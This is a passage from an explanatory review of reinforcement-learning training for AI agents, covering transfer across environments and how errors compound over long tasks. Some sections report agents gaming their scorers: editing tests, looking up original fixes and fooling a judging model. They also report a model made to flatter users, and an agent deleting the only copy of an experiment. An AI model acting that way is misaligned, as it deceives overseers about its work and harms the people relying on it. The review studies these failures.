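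The most convincing reply is that language models have already learned so much before RL begins. Douglas recalled that in older RL experiments, scores stayed flat for a long time while the system learned the basic mechanics of its environment. A language model has already learned roughly what a file, a website or an invoice is, so it earns some reward almost immediately. Raising the success rate from 1% to 50% makes each result about 12 times more informative. Douglas thought this prior knowledge was the main difference from AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, which had no comparable starting point for real-world tasks. He also conceded that there was no evidence of models learning from as few examples as people do. The benefit of prior knowledge also depends on what the pretraining data contained, and they are likely to contain little about work that people seldom record.

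### Patel's doubts about computer use

Operating a desktop or a website is work of this kind. Douglas told Patel that it did not differ fundamentally from software engineering, except that it was slightly harder to turn into tasks with reliable scores. He said models could already see the screen and reason about what was on it.

In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel gave three reasons for doubt. First, Patel argued, an agent might have to work for two hours before anyone could see whether it had succeeded, and processing images of the screen makes each attempt take even more compute. Second, there was no large collection of computer-use recordings for pretraining. Patel allowed that text might teach a model a lot about how interfaces work, and that models might write millions of practice interfaces, but had seen no public evidence that models had come to need less data. Third,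 the engineering is slow. It took about two years to get from GPT-4 to o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, even though training a model on mathematics and code with checkable answers sounds simple. Patel expected the harder problem of computer use to take longer than the labs thought.

All three are reasons to expect slow progress, and a supporter of the training-gap explanation could accept them all. The second is almost the same as Mechanize's own argument, and Patel quoted the comparison with 1980.

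In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Grant Sanderson – AI and the future of math* (2026), Patel argued that computer use had lagged because it lacks what he calls grindability, the chance to repeat the same task thousands of times from the same starting point. The results are often easy to check, for example by seeing whether a package is on its way, but a shop such as Amazon would block a thousand agents that tried the same checkout at once. When every attempt starts from an identical copy of a code repository, the developer knows that any difference in the results came from what the agent did. On a live website or in a financial market, the starting conditions keep changing, so it is much harder to tell which action made the difference.

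Barber and Denain's interviews support this account and show developers working around the problem. Amazon blocks most AI agents, so environment companies build copies of websites. A simple copy costs around $20,000, and a faithful copy of a complex product such as the messaging service Slack may cost $300,000. One researcher complained that many copies were so buggy that they were useless. At these prices a developer can copy the most common office programs but not every site an employee might visit. An agent would need far fewer copies if it learned more from each attempt, so the shortage of practice is partly a result of inefficient learning.

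### Work that no program can score

Copying a website helps only if the agent's work can be scored automatically. Erdil and colleagues acknowledge that this is a serious difficulty even in software. A test can check that a program works, but it is much harder to check whether the code will be easy to maintain, whether an early decision will cause trouble later, or whether the agent understood a customer with only a vague idea of what they wanted. Without scores for these parts of the job, they write, nobody can know whether an agent could work as an independent engineer.

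A list of specific criteria can sometimes replace a test. Douglas cited OpenAI research in which doctors wrote criteria for marking answers to medical questions, such as whether an answer mentioned a certain risk, and models applied the criteria well enough to do the grading. His rule of thumb was that a model can probably apply any criterion an ordinary person could. Judging art or fine writing is harder. Sanderson, who makes educational math videos, suggested that models may be able to tell a mediocre student essay from a good one, but not a good student essay from one people would choose to read.

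Another possibility is to judge only the final outcome of a long project. Douglas pointed out that it is easy to measure whether an agent made money on the internet, although earning it requires a hierarchy of skills. But such a goal gives the agent many chances to earn its reward dishonestly, and it provides only one score after perhaps weeks of work, which brings back the problem of too little information.

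Users' reactions would be a cheaper source of scores, but they can mislead. Douglas often closed a coding suggestion that was 90% right and copied out the useful part, which a training system might record as a failure. Approval can be just as misleading, and Douglas mentioned a case at OpenAI where it had helped make a model flatter its users. Zhang considers reliable checking the main bottleneck in building environments. More spending on environments would help least with this problem, because training on more badly scored tasks teaches agents to get high scores without doing the work well.

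### A new environment for every skill

Patel's most fundamental objection is that needing all these environments is a sign that something is missing. People do not rehearse every program they might use before they start work. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel argues that training models in advance on web browsers and spreadsheets is pointless if they will soon learn on the job, and that human-level AI is not close if they won't. Patel quotes the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who compared the spending on expert-written examples to the expert systems of earlier decades, in which programmers tried to write specialists' knowledge into software.

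An exchange at a dinner illustrates Patel's argument. A biologist described having to decide whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher answered that image classification was a standard problem and that training a model for it would be easy. Patel thought this missed the point, because each laboratory prepares its slides in its own way and the biologist's next small task would be different again. At the prices that Barber and Denain report, a developer might spend a few thousand dollars on a task that millions of users share, but would be unlikely to spend that much on one that a single laboratory needs for a month.

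Bricken had already answered part of this objection by pointing out that people need teaching too. Someone who opens the image editor Photoshop for the first time will probably look for a demonstration. But one demonstration is often enough for a person, while RL needs many attempts. Patel also considers the reply that teaching a skill once in training is more efficient than teaching it again for every customer. He accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but thinks people who make this argument underestimate how much of most jobs is specific to one company.

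Patel's inference from the labs' behaviour is weaker. He argues that labs would not teach models to make consultants' slides if they expected to automate AI research soon and leave the rest to the automated researchers. But a lab might teach this because customers will pay for good slides now. A lab that agreed with Mechanize would also buy environments for many kinds of work, since it would expect the variety to produce general ability. The spending is therefore consistent with both explanations.

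Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed with Mechanize in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026). He compared RL to early pretraining, when models trained on a narrow range of text did badly on other kinds, and general ability came with training on text from across the internet. On this view, nobody intends to build an environment for every skill, just as nobody wrote a separate collection of text for every topic. If the comparison is right, agents should need less practice to learn each new skill as their training becomes more varied, until they can pick up one laboratory's way of preparing slides from a few examples.

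## What agent-specific training has achieved in experiments

Amodei's prediction is about training on a scale few companies can afford, but smaller research groups have tested the idea behind it. They take an existing model, train it with RL in simulated environments, change as little else as possible, and compare its scores before and after. Most of them use small models that anyone can download, so their results are better evidence of whether this training helps than of how much it could help.

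### A training loop in five environments

In *AgentGym-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, in five environments. WebArena has working copies of websites such as a shop and a discussion forum. Deep Search has questions that take several web searches to answer. TextCraft is a text-only crafting game, BabyAI is a grid of rooms in which the agent finds and moves objects, and SciWorld is a simulated science laboratory.

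In one WebArena task, the agent has to find a forum called "pittsburgh", open a popular thread and subscribe. The software resets its copy of the site and gives the model the page as text, with a number beside each link and button. The model writes its reasoning and one action, such as clicking link 232. A server carries out the action and returns the new page, and this repeats until the model stops or runs out of turns. A program then scores the rollout 1 if the agent has subscribed and 0 if it hasn't.

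The training software runs several rollouts of the same task and compares their scores. In the method that most of these studies use, called GRPO, each rollout gets an advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

where *rᵢ* is its score, *r̄* is the average score of the group and *σ* is the group's standard deviation. If two of eight rollouts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The algorithm then adjusts the weights to make everything the model wrote in the successful rollouts more likely and everything it wrote in the failed ones less likely. If all eight fail, there is nothing to compare and the model learns nothing from them. Useless clicks in a successful rollout also become more likely, which may be one reason why the trained web agent still clicked and scrolled more than it needed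 to.

The table gives success rates in percent for the best version of the trained model and for two leading commercial models of the time.

| Environment | Before training | After training | OpenAI o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 9.8 | 26.0 | 34.0 | 28.0 |
| Deep Search | 18.8 | 38.3 | 49.5 | 36.5 |
| TextCraft | 42.0 | 91.0 | 93.0 | 94.0 |
| BabyAI | 66.7 | 96.7 | 94.4 | 87.8 |
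| SciWorld | 1.5 | 57.0 | 41.5 | 12.5 |

Xi and colleagues report an average gain of 33.65 points. Averaged over the five environments, the small model scored about the same as o3 and ten points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although the commercial models had presumably not been trained in them. It improved most where the rules were clear and consistent, and least on websites and in web search. In SciWorld, its score rose from 0% to 89% on finding objects but stayed at 0% on mixing chemicals.

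The limit on turns also affected how much training improved scores. In Deep Search, when the researchers allowed ten turns from the start, scores rose quickly and then collapsed. With five turns, they rose steadily but levelled off early. Raising the limit in stages gave the best final result, so the early plateau came from the training method, not the model.

Much of the improvement came from succeeding more often at tasks the untrained model could already solve occasionally. When the untrained and trained models each had 64 attempts at every task, the trained model's lead was only about 7 points on SciWorld and 5.5 on Deep Search. Still, *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that trained agents stayed ahead of untrained ones on several benchmarks no matter how many attempts both had. Their advantage shrank, and sometimes reversed, when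 the researchers cut the number of turns, so the training evidently teaches agents, in part, to make use of a long interaction.

### Thousands of terminal tasks

Several studies in 2026 trained agents on thousands of tasks in a terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. They usually tested the agents on Terminal-Bench, which has 89 such tasks in version 2.1.

In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) generated 13,565 terminal environments and trained Qwen models of four sizes in them, using RL alone. A run took one to two days on eight servers with Nvidia H100 chips. Success on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose from 1.9% to 5.3% for the model with 2 billion weights, from 15.5% to 24.6% for the one with 4 billion, and from 20.5% to 29.6% for the one with 9 billion, but only from 43.6% to 43.9% for the one with 27 billion. *SETA* (2026) reports a similar pattern on version 2.0. Training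 raised a small Qwen model from 3.6% to 12%, but raised the much stronger DeepSeek-V4-Flash only from 40% to 43%, little more than the margin of error.

However, such training can still help a model that is already fairly good, as Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) found in *T1*. Their Qwen model, with 122 billion weights, started at 43.8%, almost exactly where the 27-billion model had started, and they used a similar number of tasks, 15,000. Training on examples of the work raised its score to 49.4%, and RL then raised it to 64.0%. Yang and colleagues gave credit for each test passed, while Ivison and colleagues mostly used a single score for the outcome. Yang and colleagues also switched off the model's written-out reasoning, which may have left more room for improvement. There are too many differences to tell which one mattered, but the number of tasks clearly did not determine the gain.

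The T1 run also shows that a plateau can be misleading. The score stayed between 55% and 57% from step 20 to step 60, then reached 61.8% at step 70 and 64.0% at step 110. Anyone who had stopped at step 60 would probably have underestimated the ceiling by about seven points. The final score is probably slightly too high, because the researchers chose the best of many checkpoints by its score on the test itself.

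RL helped less with the hardest tasks. On Terminal-Bench, it raised success from 58% to 78% on tasks rated medium, but only from 30% to 33% on those rated hard. On a separate benchmark of longer tasks, the average score rose from 23.6 to 27.9 out of 100. After training, the agent used three times as many turns, and on six tasks that it failed, it continued for 164 to 473 turns. Difficulty alone may not explain the small gains, since RL added almost ten points on another set of 100 hard terminal tasks.

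There is less evidence of this kind for computer use. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports that scores rose as its developers scaled up the model, the tasks and the computing infrastructure, so it is unclear how much the environments contributed.

### Why transfer is the better test

Both explanations are consistent with a gain on tasks like those in training. Supporters of the training-gap explanation expect practice to help, while supporters of the missing-capability explanation can reply that RL has taught the model the rules of one environment and that it would have to start again in any other. A gain in an environment that was absent from training is harder to dismiss. The model cannot have memorized the layout of a website it has never visited, so it must have learned something more general, such as checking the result of each action before taking the next.

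Success on new tasks from a familiar source can overstate this general ability. Gandhi, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Endless Terminals*, trained models on 3,255 automatically generated terminal tasks and tested them on others from the same generator. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 10.7% to 53.3%, and a Qwen model with 8 billion weights reached 59.0%. Yet *SETA* lists an Endless Terminals model of that size at 6.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. A lower score was expected because Terminal-Bench is harder, but the score on generated tasks poorly predicted the Terminal-Bench result.

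### Training in one environment and testing in others

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, tested transfer most directly. They trained Qwen2.5-7B in one environment at a time and then tested it in all five: TextCraft, BabyAI, WebShop (an online shop), SearchQA (a set of search questions) and AlfWorld (a household simulated in text). The table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points, compared with the untrained model.

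| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | AlfWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +57.9 | +2.1 | +7.1 | −2.4 | +12.2 |
| SearchQA | +18.5 | +14.9 | +1.6 | −9.8 | +13.3 |
| TextCraft | +9.7 | +1.0 | +47.3 | +4.9 | +11.0 |
| AlfWorld | +5.7 | −1.6 | +2.5 | +65.4 | +5.9 |
| BabyAI | −18.3 | −1.8 | +5.6 | +1.6 | +21.8 |

The average gain was about 41 points in the environment used for training but 3.4 points in the others, so about 92% of it did not carry over. Even so, 15 of the 20 results in unfamiliar environments were gains.

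The largest successful transfer was from SearchQA to WebShop. The untrained agent tended to paste the whole instruction into the shop's search box. After training on SearchQA, it searched for the key details and picked the right product. The worst regression was from BabyAI to WebShop, where the success rate fell from 28.6% to 10.3%. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and the researchers found that the agent had learned to depend on that list. WebShop provides no such list, and the agent often failed to produce a valid action there.

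Difficulty was much less of a barrier than unfamiliar rules. Training the model only on the easier WebShop tasks raised its success on the harder ones from 17% to 78%. The researchers also had another model classify the agents' failures. Inconsistent memory of the situation accounted for 4.3% of WebShop failures by agents trained in WebShop and 21.9% of failures by agents trained elsewhere. Since these errors were rarer after practice in WebShop itself, a lack of experience must have contributed to them, though a supporter of the missing-capability explanation could also take them as a sign of weak state tracking.

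### Varying the number of environments

These results all concern transfer from a single environment, and supporters of the training-gap explanation already concede that narrow training transfers badly. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) formalizes this point. Adding tasks within one environment improves the expected score under that environment's rules, which is a different objective from the expected score across many sets of rules. A fairer test of the explanation is whether transfer improves as the number of training environments grows.

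*Agent World Model* (2026) describes such a test. The researchers had a language model write small simulated services, each with a database and about 35 tools, and trained Qwen models by RL on up to 526 of them. A run had up to 96 updates, each based on 1,024 rollouts. They tested the agents on three existing benchmarks: BFCL, which measures whether a model calls the right software functions; τ²-bench, which simulates customer service; and MCP-Universe, which uses real online services. Training in only ten environments made the model with 4 billion weights considerably worse. With 100 environments it improved substantially, and with 526 it improved again.

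For the model with 8 billion weights, the full set raised BFCL from 53.8% to 65.9%, τ²-bench from 26.4% to 33.5% and MCP-Universe from 6.7% to 11.2%. But the score fell from 76.4% to 70.8% on questions that test whether a model avoids calling a function when none is suitable, probably because the scoring in training always favoured using a tool. Gains were also smaller on tasks that needed more steps. On BFCL, they were 26.7 points for simple tasks, 15.3 for medium ones and 1.1 for hard ones.

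Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-World*, went further, increasing the number of training environments from zero to 1,978. The average score on four kinds of test task rose from 18.4% to 38.5%, and the score on web search tasks rose from 7% to 47%. Most of the improvement came from the first 500 environments, and adding more helped less and less.

The curve may have flattened because it was approaching a ceiling near 40%, or because the last increase in environments was proportionally smaller. Going from 10 environments to 500 multiplies the number by 50, while going from 500 to 1,978 multiplies it by only four, so a score that rose steadily with the logarithm of the number would also look flatter at the end. Some of the improvement may also be due to imitation. Dong and colleagues first trained their models to imitate 40,000 rollouts from a stronger model, and the score at zero environments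 matches that of the original Qwen model without this stage.

How well training transfers may depend on what the environments are like as well as how many there are. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) reports that agents did better in unfamiliar domains after training in environments with richer information and more complex planning. Adding small amounts of irrelevant material to what the agent saw during training also consistently improved transfer. Some of the dependence on one environment's quirks, as in the BabyAI case, may therefore be easy to prevent.

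### Familiar formats and similar tasks

An agent can improve on a test that was absent from its training by learning something much narrower than general ability. It may only have learned to write its commands in the right format. *Agent World Model* penalizes badly formed tool calls during training. Without that penalty, over 20% of rollouts still had format errors after 50 updates.

Comparing *Agent World Model* with *Agent-World* suggests that test format strongly affects scores. *Agent World Model* reports that training raised the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on one BFCL category of simple function calls from 59.6% to 80.4%. *Agent-World* reports 90.2% for the same untrained model on the category of that name in a later version of the benchmark, and 83.3% after its own training. *Agent World Model* had adapted the benchmark so that the agent reached every function through two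 general-purpose tools, so much of its gain may come from learning to use those tools.

The scaffold affects comparisons with commercial models too. Yang and colleagues' agent beat OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on Terminal-Bench by 64.0% to 54.8% in the scaffold their agent had trained with, but GPT-5.4 has scored 77.3% in OpenAI's own scaffold. Ivison and colleagues controlled for this effect by testing their 9-billion-parameter model in other scaffolds after training. On an easier version of Terminal-Bench, the model gained 16 points in the scaffold used for training and between 8 and 14 points in three others, so at least half of the gain did not depend on the training scaffold.

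Training tasks may also resemble the test. *Agent World Model* reports that a rival system, EnvScaler, raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score by 13 points on τ²-bench but lowered it by 17 on BFCL. A plausible reason is that EnvScaler built its environments from existing tasks that may overlap with τ²-bench. Ivison and colleagues searched for 13-word sequences shared by their tasks and Terminal-Bench and found no sign of overlap. This method detects copied text but misses similar tasks that are worded differently.

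More convincingly, terminal training also improved the 9-billion-parameter model's results on different kinds of tests. Its score rose from 46.2% to 55.3% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of faults in real software projects. With a terminal available, its score on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics contest, rose from 72.2% to 93.3%. It had learned to use the terminal to work through geometry problems, which the original model did not do. Ivison and colleagues had not trained it on contest mathematics, so an agentic skill transferred to a different kind of task, though still one that a program can mark.

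### Agents that learn to fool the scorer

Many training tasks have weak scorers. Ivison and colleagues had a language model inspect their generated tasks, and it judged that 76.4% had tests too weak to enforce a correct solution and that 10.9% gave away the answer. Older collections can be just as poor. *Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents* (2026) kept only 127 of 47,678 public terminal environments after filtering for quality and solvability. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined 873 rollouts that developers had used to train a coding agent. In 19.4% of them, the agent's change passed the tests but behaved differently from the correct fix in a case the bug report described.

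Some of these agents may have made mistakes that the tests missed, while others find shortcuts. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists several that coding agents use, including looking up the original fix and editing the tests. Its researchers removed the obvious leaks before training but found that this was not enough, because better agents may discover shortcuts that nobody anticipated. So the researchers also monitored the agents' behaviour during RL. In experiments for *Gaia2* (2026), an agent learned to fool the model judging its work, until the researchers added another check.

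Exploiting a scorer inflates an agent's score on the training tasks, but the trick is unlikely to work on a separate benchmark with a better scorer. It can therefore make gains in training look too large and transfer look too small. Ivison and colleagues' results fit this account. After they repaired the weak tests, they trained a new copy of the 9-billion-parameter model, which scored 65.6% on the easier version of Terminal-Bench, compared with 59.8% for a copy trained on the unrepaired tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2.1 the difference was smaller, 29.6% against 27.3%, and could be due to chance.

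### How the predictions have fared so far

The training-gap explanation predicts that practice will produce large gains, and it does, even in small models. Its bolder prediction, that transfer improves as training covers more environments, also holds over the range researchers have tested. Training in ten environments hurt transfer and training in hundreds improved it, as Barnett and colleagues' argument would suggest.

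Experiments have so far shown little sign of the quick adaptation to entirely new tasks that they also predict. Dong and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model, trained on nearly 2,000 environments, scored only 8.9% on MCP-Mark, a demanding test of work with online services, up from 2.4% for the original model. But the terminal studies used at most tens of thousands of tasks, far fewer than the roughly 11 million that Mechanize's target would need. Much larger models may also make better use of varied training tasks.

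The missing-capability explanation correctly predicts that gains will carry over better to similar environments than to unfamiliar ones. The very small improvement on the longest BFCL tasks also fits it, although the cause could equally be that the model is small and had little practice at long tasks. The explanation's central prediction is that training will not enable agents to learn a new job while doing it. These experiments barely test this, because the agent retains nothing from one test task to the next.

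## How small errors add up over long tasks

In *Agent World Model*, training raised scores a lot on simple tasks but hardly at all on tasks that needed many steps. Agents may lack an ability that only long tasks require, or they may simply have more chances to go wrong when a task has more steps.

### Accuracy per step

Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right with probability *p*, independently of the other steps, and a single mistake ruins the task. Its chance of completing *n* steps is *pⁿ*. Setting this equal to one half gives the length of task that it completes half the time:

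$$n_{50} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.5% | 138 | 45 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Halving the error rate doubles the length of task a model can handle. On an exam with 100 one-step questions, a model with 99.9% accuracy would get only about one more question right than a model with 99% accuracy, yet it could handle tasks ten times as long. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) concludes from this formula that progress can look slow on short tests while the length of task that models can do grows quickly. The AI researcher Yann LeCun used the same arithmetic, with similar assumptions, in a 2023 talk with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". His view differs from the paper's on whether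 *p* will keep rising.

A hard mathematics problem can also take hundreds of reasoning steps, so the number of steps alone does not distinguish agents from models solving contest problems. But such a model can reread its work and start again, whereas an agent that has deleted a file may be unable to recover it.

### A half-life for agents

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord applied the same idea to METR's results, with minutes of human working time in place of steps. If an agent has a constant chance of failing in each of those minutes, its success rate falls like the activity of a radioactive sample:

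$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, and METR's time horizon *h* is the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

Ord found that this curve fitted the data roughly as well as METR's, though it has one adjustable number instead of two. It fitted better for some models and worse for others. METR noted that where human time predicts difficulty well, longer tasks may contain more steps that must all succeed, which would imply an exponential curve like Ord's rather than METR's logistic curve. Questions about videos are an exception. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% correctly for videos of under two minutes and still answered 67% correctly for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. METR suspects that a question about a long video takes no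 more steps than a question about a short one.

The half-life model fits less well away from the 50% mark. It implies that the horizon for 80% success is about a third of the horizon for 50%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the measured horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord considered within the margin of error. But Kwa and colleagues report that models' 80% horizons were generally four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. People depart from the curve even more. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant failure rate would put their success rate below 1% at 12 hours, but it was still above 20%. (Ord gives the prediction as 6.25%, which is the value for six hours.) People may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or the human data may mix experts with weaker workers.

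Longer tasks have more steps, but they may also be harder. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* treats a task's length like the rating of a chess opponent, so that an agent with horizon *h* has an *h*/(*h* + *t*) chance of completing a task of length *t*. This gives a 33% chance of success on a task twice as long as the horizon, compared with 25% in Ord's model, and 9% instead of 0.1% on a task ten times as long. The two models are hard to tell apart near the horizon. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted both kinds of curve to a set of mathematical programming problems and got almost the same ranking of AI models from each.

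### Whether the failure rate changes during a task

Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a curve that allows the failure rate to change:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^k}$$

The number *λ* sets the overall scale. When *k* is 1, the failure rate is constant; when *k* is below 1, it falls as a task goes on; and when *k* is above 1, it rises. Hamilton found values of *k* below 1 for every model, mostly 0.6 to 0.9 for the best ones, and 0.37 for people. Newer models had lower failure rates overall but not lower values of *k*. Similarly, Nguyen and Fithian found that the kind of curve METR uses predicted results better when all AI systems shared one slope. Progress has lengthened horizons without much changing how steeply success rates fall around them as tasks get longer.

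In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted Hamilton's result and dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate. He also warned that the horizon for 99% success is one-twentieth as long on Hamilton's curve as on METR's, and that it is impossible to tell from the data which curve is right.

However, the failure rate can seem to fall across many tasks even if it is constant within each one. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of 30 minutes and the other half have a half-life of eight hours. Success would be about 36% on four-hour tasks and 25% on eight-hour tasks. A single constant failure rate that gave 36% at four hours would give 13% at eight. The rate seems to fall only because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easier kind. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proved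 that a curve like METR's with a slope *β* below 1 is compatible with failure rates that fall, stay constant or rise within each task.

Zhao then used METR's repeated rollouts to check whether the failure rate rises or falls during a task. If the rate is constant, two rollouts of a one-hour task carry as much risk as one rollout of a two-hour task, so an agent should be as likely to pass both one-hour rollouts as to pass the two-hour one. If it passes both one-hour rollouts more often than that, the second hour of the longer task must carry extra risk.

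No model in METR's data clearly showed a falling rate. In the older of two data releases, all five leading models showed signs of a rising rate. In the newer release, three of the five leading models that Zhao could test with rollouts from separate batches showed the same pattern, but none of ten did when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people on. Even a clear result could be read two ways, because a two-hour task may be harder, minute for minute, than a one-hour task, and METR's data never include the same task at two lengths.

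### Carrying out a plan that is already written

Sinha and colleagues avoided this problem by making every step equally hard. They gave models a dictionary that paired 100 five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. If "drive" is 12 and "alone" is −40, the correct total is 12 after the first word and −28 after the second. The words arrive in order and the dictionary is in the context window, so the model doesn't need to plan or use outside knowledge.

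The researchers first tested Qwen and Gemma models with 4 to 32 billion weights, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best model, with 32 billion weights, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% on every turn, it would have had about a 50% chance of completing 69. Larger models lasted longer, although the smaller ones had all the knowledge the task required.

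Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so old mistakes carried forward cannot explain the fall. To find the cause, they rewrote the models' earlier answers. With an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, apparently because the text was so long. Models with more than 200 billion weights largely overcame this effect. The more wrong answers the researchers put into the history, the further accuracy fell, even in larger models.

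A model is more likely to make mistakes when its context already contains its own earlier mistakes, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Pretraining teaches a model to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and a text full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum.

When models reasoned before each answer, earlier mistakes no longer made later ones more likely. Qwen models that did so were just as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to look for the right answer instead of the most likely continuation. The software also removed their earlier reasoning, which may have helped by letting them approach each turn afresh. Cutting old turns from the context window also helped a model that did not reason. Telling models to check their earlier totals had mixed results, partly because the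 checking used up the context window and introduced new mistakes.

Reasoning also increased how many additions a model could do in a single turn with 80% accuracy. Without reasoning, even the very large models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 managed no more than six. Among the models that used it, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. The *pⁿ* formula implies that GPT-5 made about one error in 10,000 steps and Claude Sonnet 4 about one in 2,000, a difference too small for an ordinary exam to detect.

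Adding numbers is far simpler than most work people would give an agent, so Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures on more realistic benchmarks. They judged that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA (a set of questions that require tools and web searches), 33% on WebShop and 48% on AlfWorld. These estimates are rough, because an agent that keeps repeating an action may be copying its past behaviour or may just have no better idea.

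### Longer chains and newer models

In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, calculate an MD5 hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, through 196 tool calls. The model had to pass four large numbers from call to call, and a single wrong digit would spoil the result. It was right in 21 of the 34 runs that produced an answer, or 62%. With 99% accuracy per call, it would be right only 14% of the time, so its accuracy per call was nearer 99.8%. But another 71 runs produced no answer, because the model looped or stopped early or because the researchers aborted the run. If all of those count as failures, the success rate is 20% and the accuracy per call is about 99.2%.

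The model's success collapsed when its earlier reasoning was missing from its context window. The reasoning models that Sinha and colleagues tested did well without their earlier reasoning, so the best way to manage old reasoning seems to depend on the model and the task.

Parts of a task can also fail at different rates. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, gave a small Qwen model a 400-step bookkeeping task and scored each part separately. The model made no mistakes in 8,000 steps of counting records, and its error rate in processing the current record stayed around 0.4% per step. But its error rate in recognising records it had already seen rose from 0.2% before step 200 to 1.1% afterwards. Some of these errors involved records from 150 or 300 steps earlier, which could come up only late in the task. In others, the model mistook new records for old ones.

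The pattern also varies between models. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 models chose their next steps best early in a task and then got worse, while GPT-5 did best in the middle. Newer models can still be vulnerable to errors in their context. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that earlier wrong answers can steer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, away from answers they initially gave with confidence.

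### Mistakes that agents repair

The *pⁿ* formula treats every mistake as fatal, but agents fix many of theirs. If an agent repairs a share *r* of its mistakes, its chance of a fatal one at each step is (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*). An agent with 99% accuracy that repairs half its mistakes should have a 50% chance of lasting 138 steps, instead of 69 without repairs. If it repairs nine in ten, that rises to 693 steps. Repairing mistakes can therefore help an agent complete longer tasks as much as avoiding them does.

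In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,403 errors by agents using desktops and websites. The agents repaired 54.8% of the errors in desktop tasks and 32.8% of those in web tasks without help, typically within two or three steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 45.6% of its desktop errors, and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 65.9%. By the formula above, that improvement would lengthen the tasks an agent could do by about 60%, even if the agent made mistakes just as often.

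Repairing only some errors helped little. Agents completed 60% of the tasks in which they repaired every error, 18% of those in which they repaired some and 21% of those in which they repaired none. One remaining error is often enough to make a task fail, in line with the simple model's assumption.

Errors also tend to follow other errors. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), Rahman, Kim and colleagues studied 2,518 rollouts in software repair, terminal work and science. After a correct step, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time in software repair and 5.3% in terminal work. After a wrong step, the rates were 40.4% and 58.1%. Part of this increase probably comes from hard tasks, which produce many wrong steps regardless of whether the previous step was correct. But the researchers also judged that 58% of mistakes in the first third of a rollout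 were new rather than consequences of earlier ones, compared with 39% in the last third.

Feedback helped agents recover from mistakes much more often. After a first mistake, they still solved 72% of the software tasks but only 19% of the terminal tasks. Yet the software agents were worse at noticing mistakes in their own reasoning, missing 76% of them. They relied on failing tests and error messages instead. The average software rollout had 28 steps. With a 3% chance of error at each step, an agent would complete that many without a mistake about 43% of the time. If it also solved the task in 72% of the other rollouts, its overall success rate would be about 84%.

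When nothing was visibly broken, agents caught their first mistake only about one time in seven. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that in 72% of failed runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the task failed, and that in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it.

In another experiment, Serval added 10 to the counter in the bookkeeping model's previous answer. In all 20 rollouts, the model kept counting from the wrong number without correcting it. When every later message included the correct count, it returned to the right number within two steps in all 20.

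Agents can't undo some mistakes even if they notice them. An agent in Rahman and colleagues' collection ran out of disk space and deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment. The automatic check still marked its task as solved.

### What better reasoning can fix

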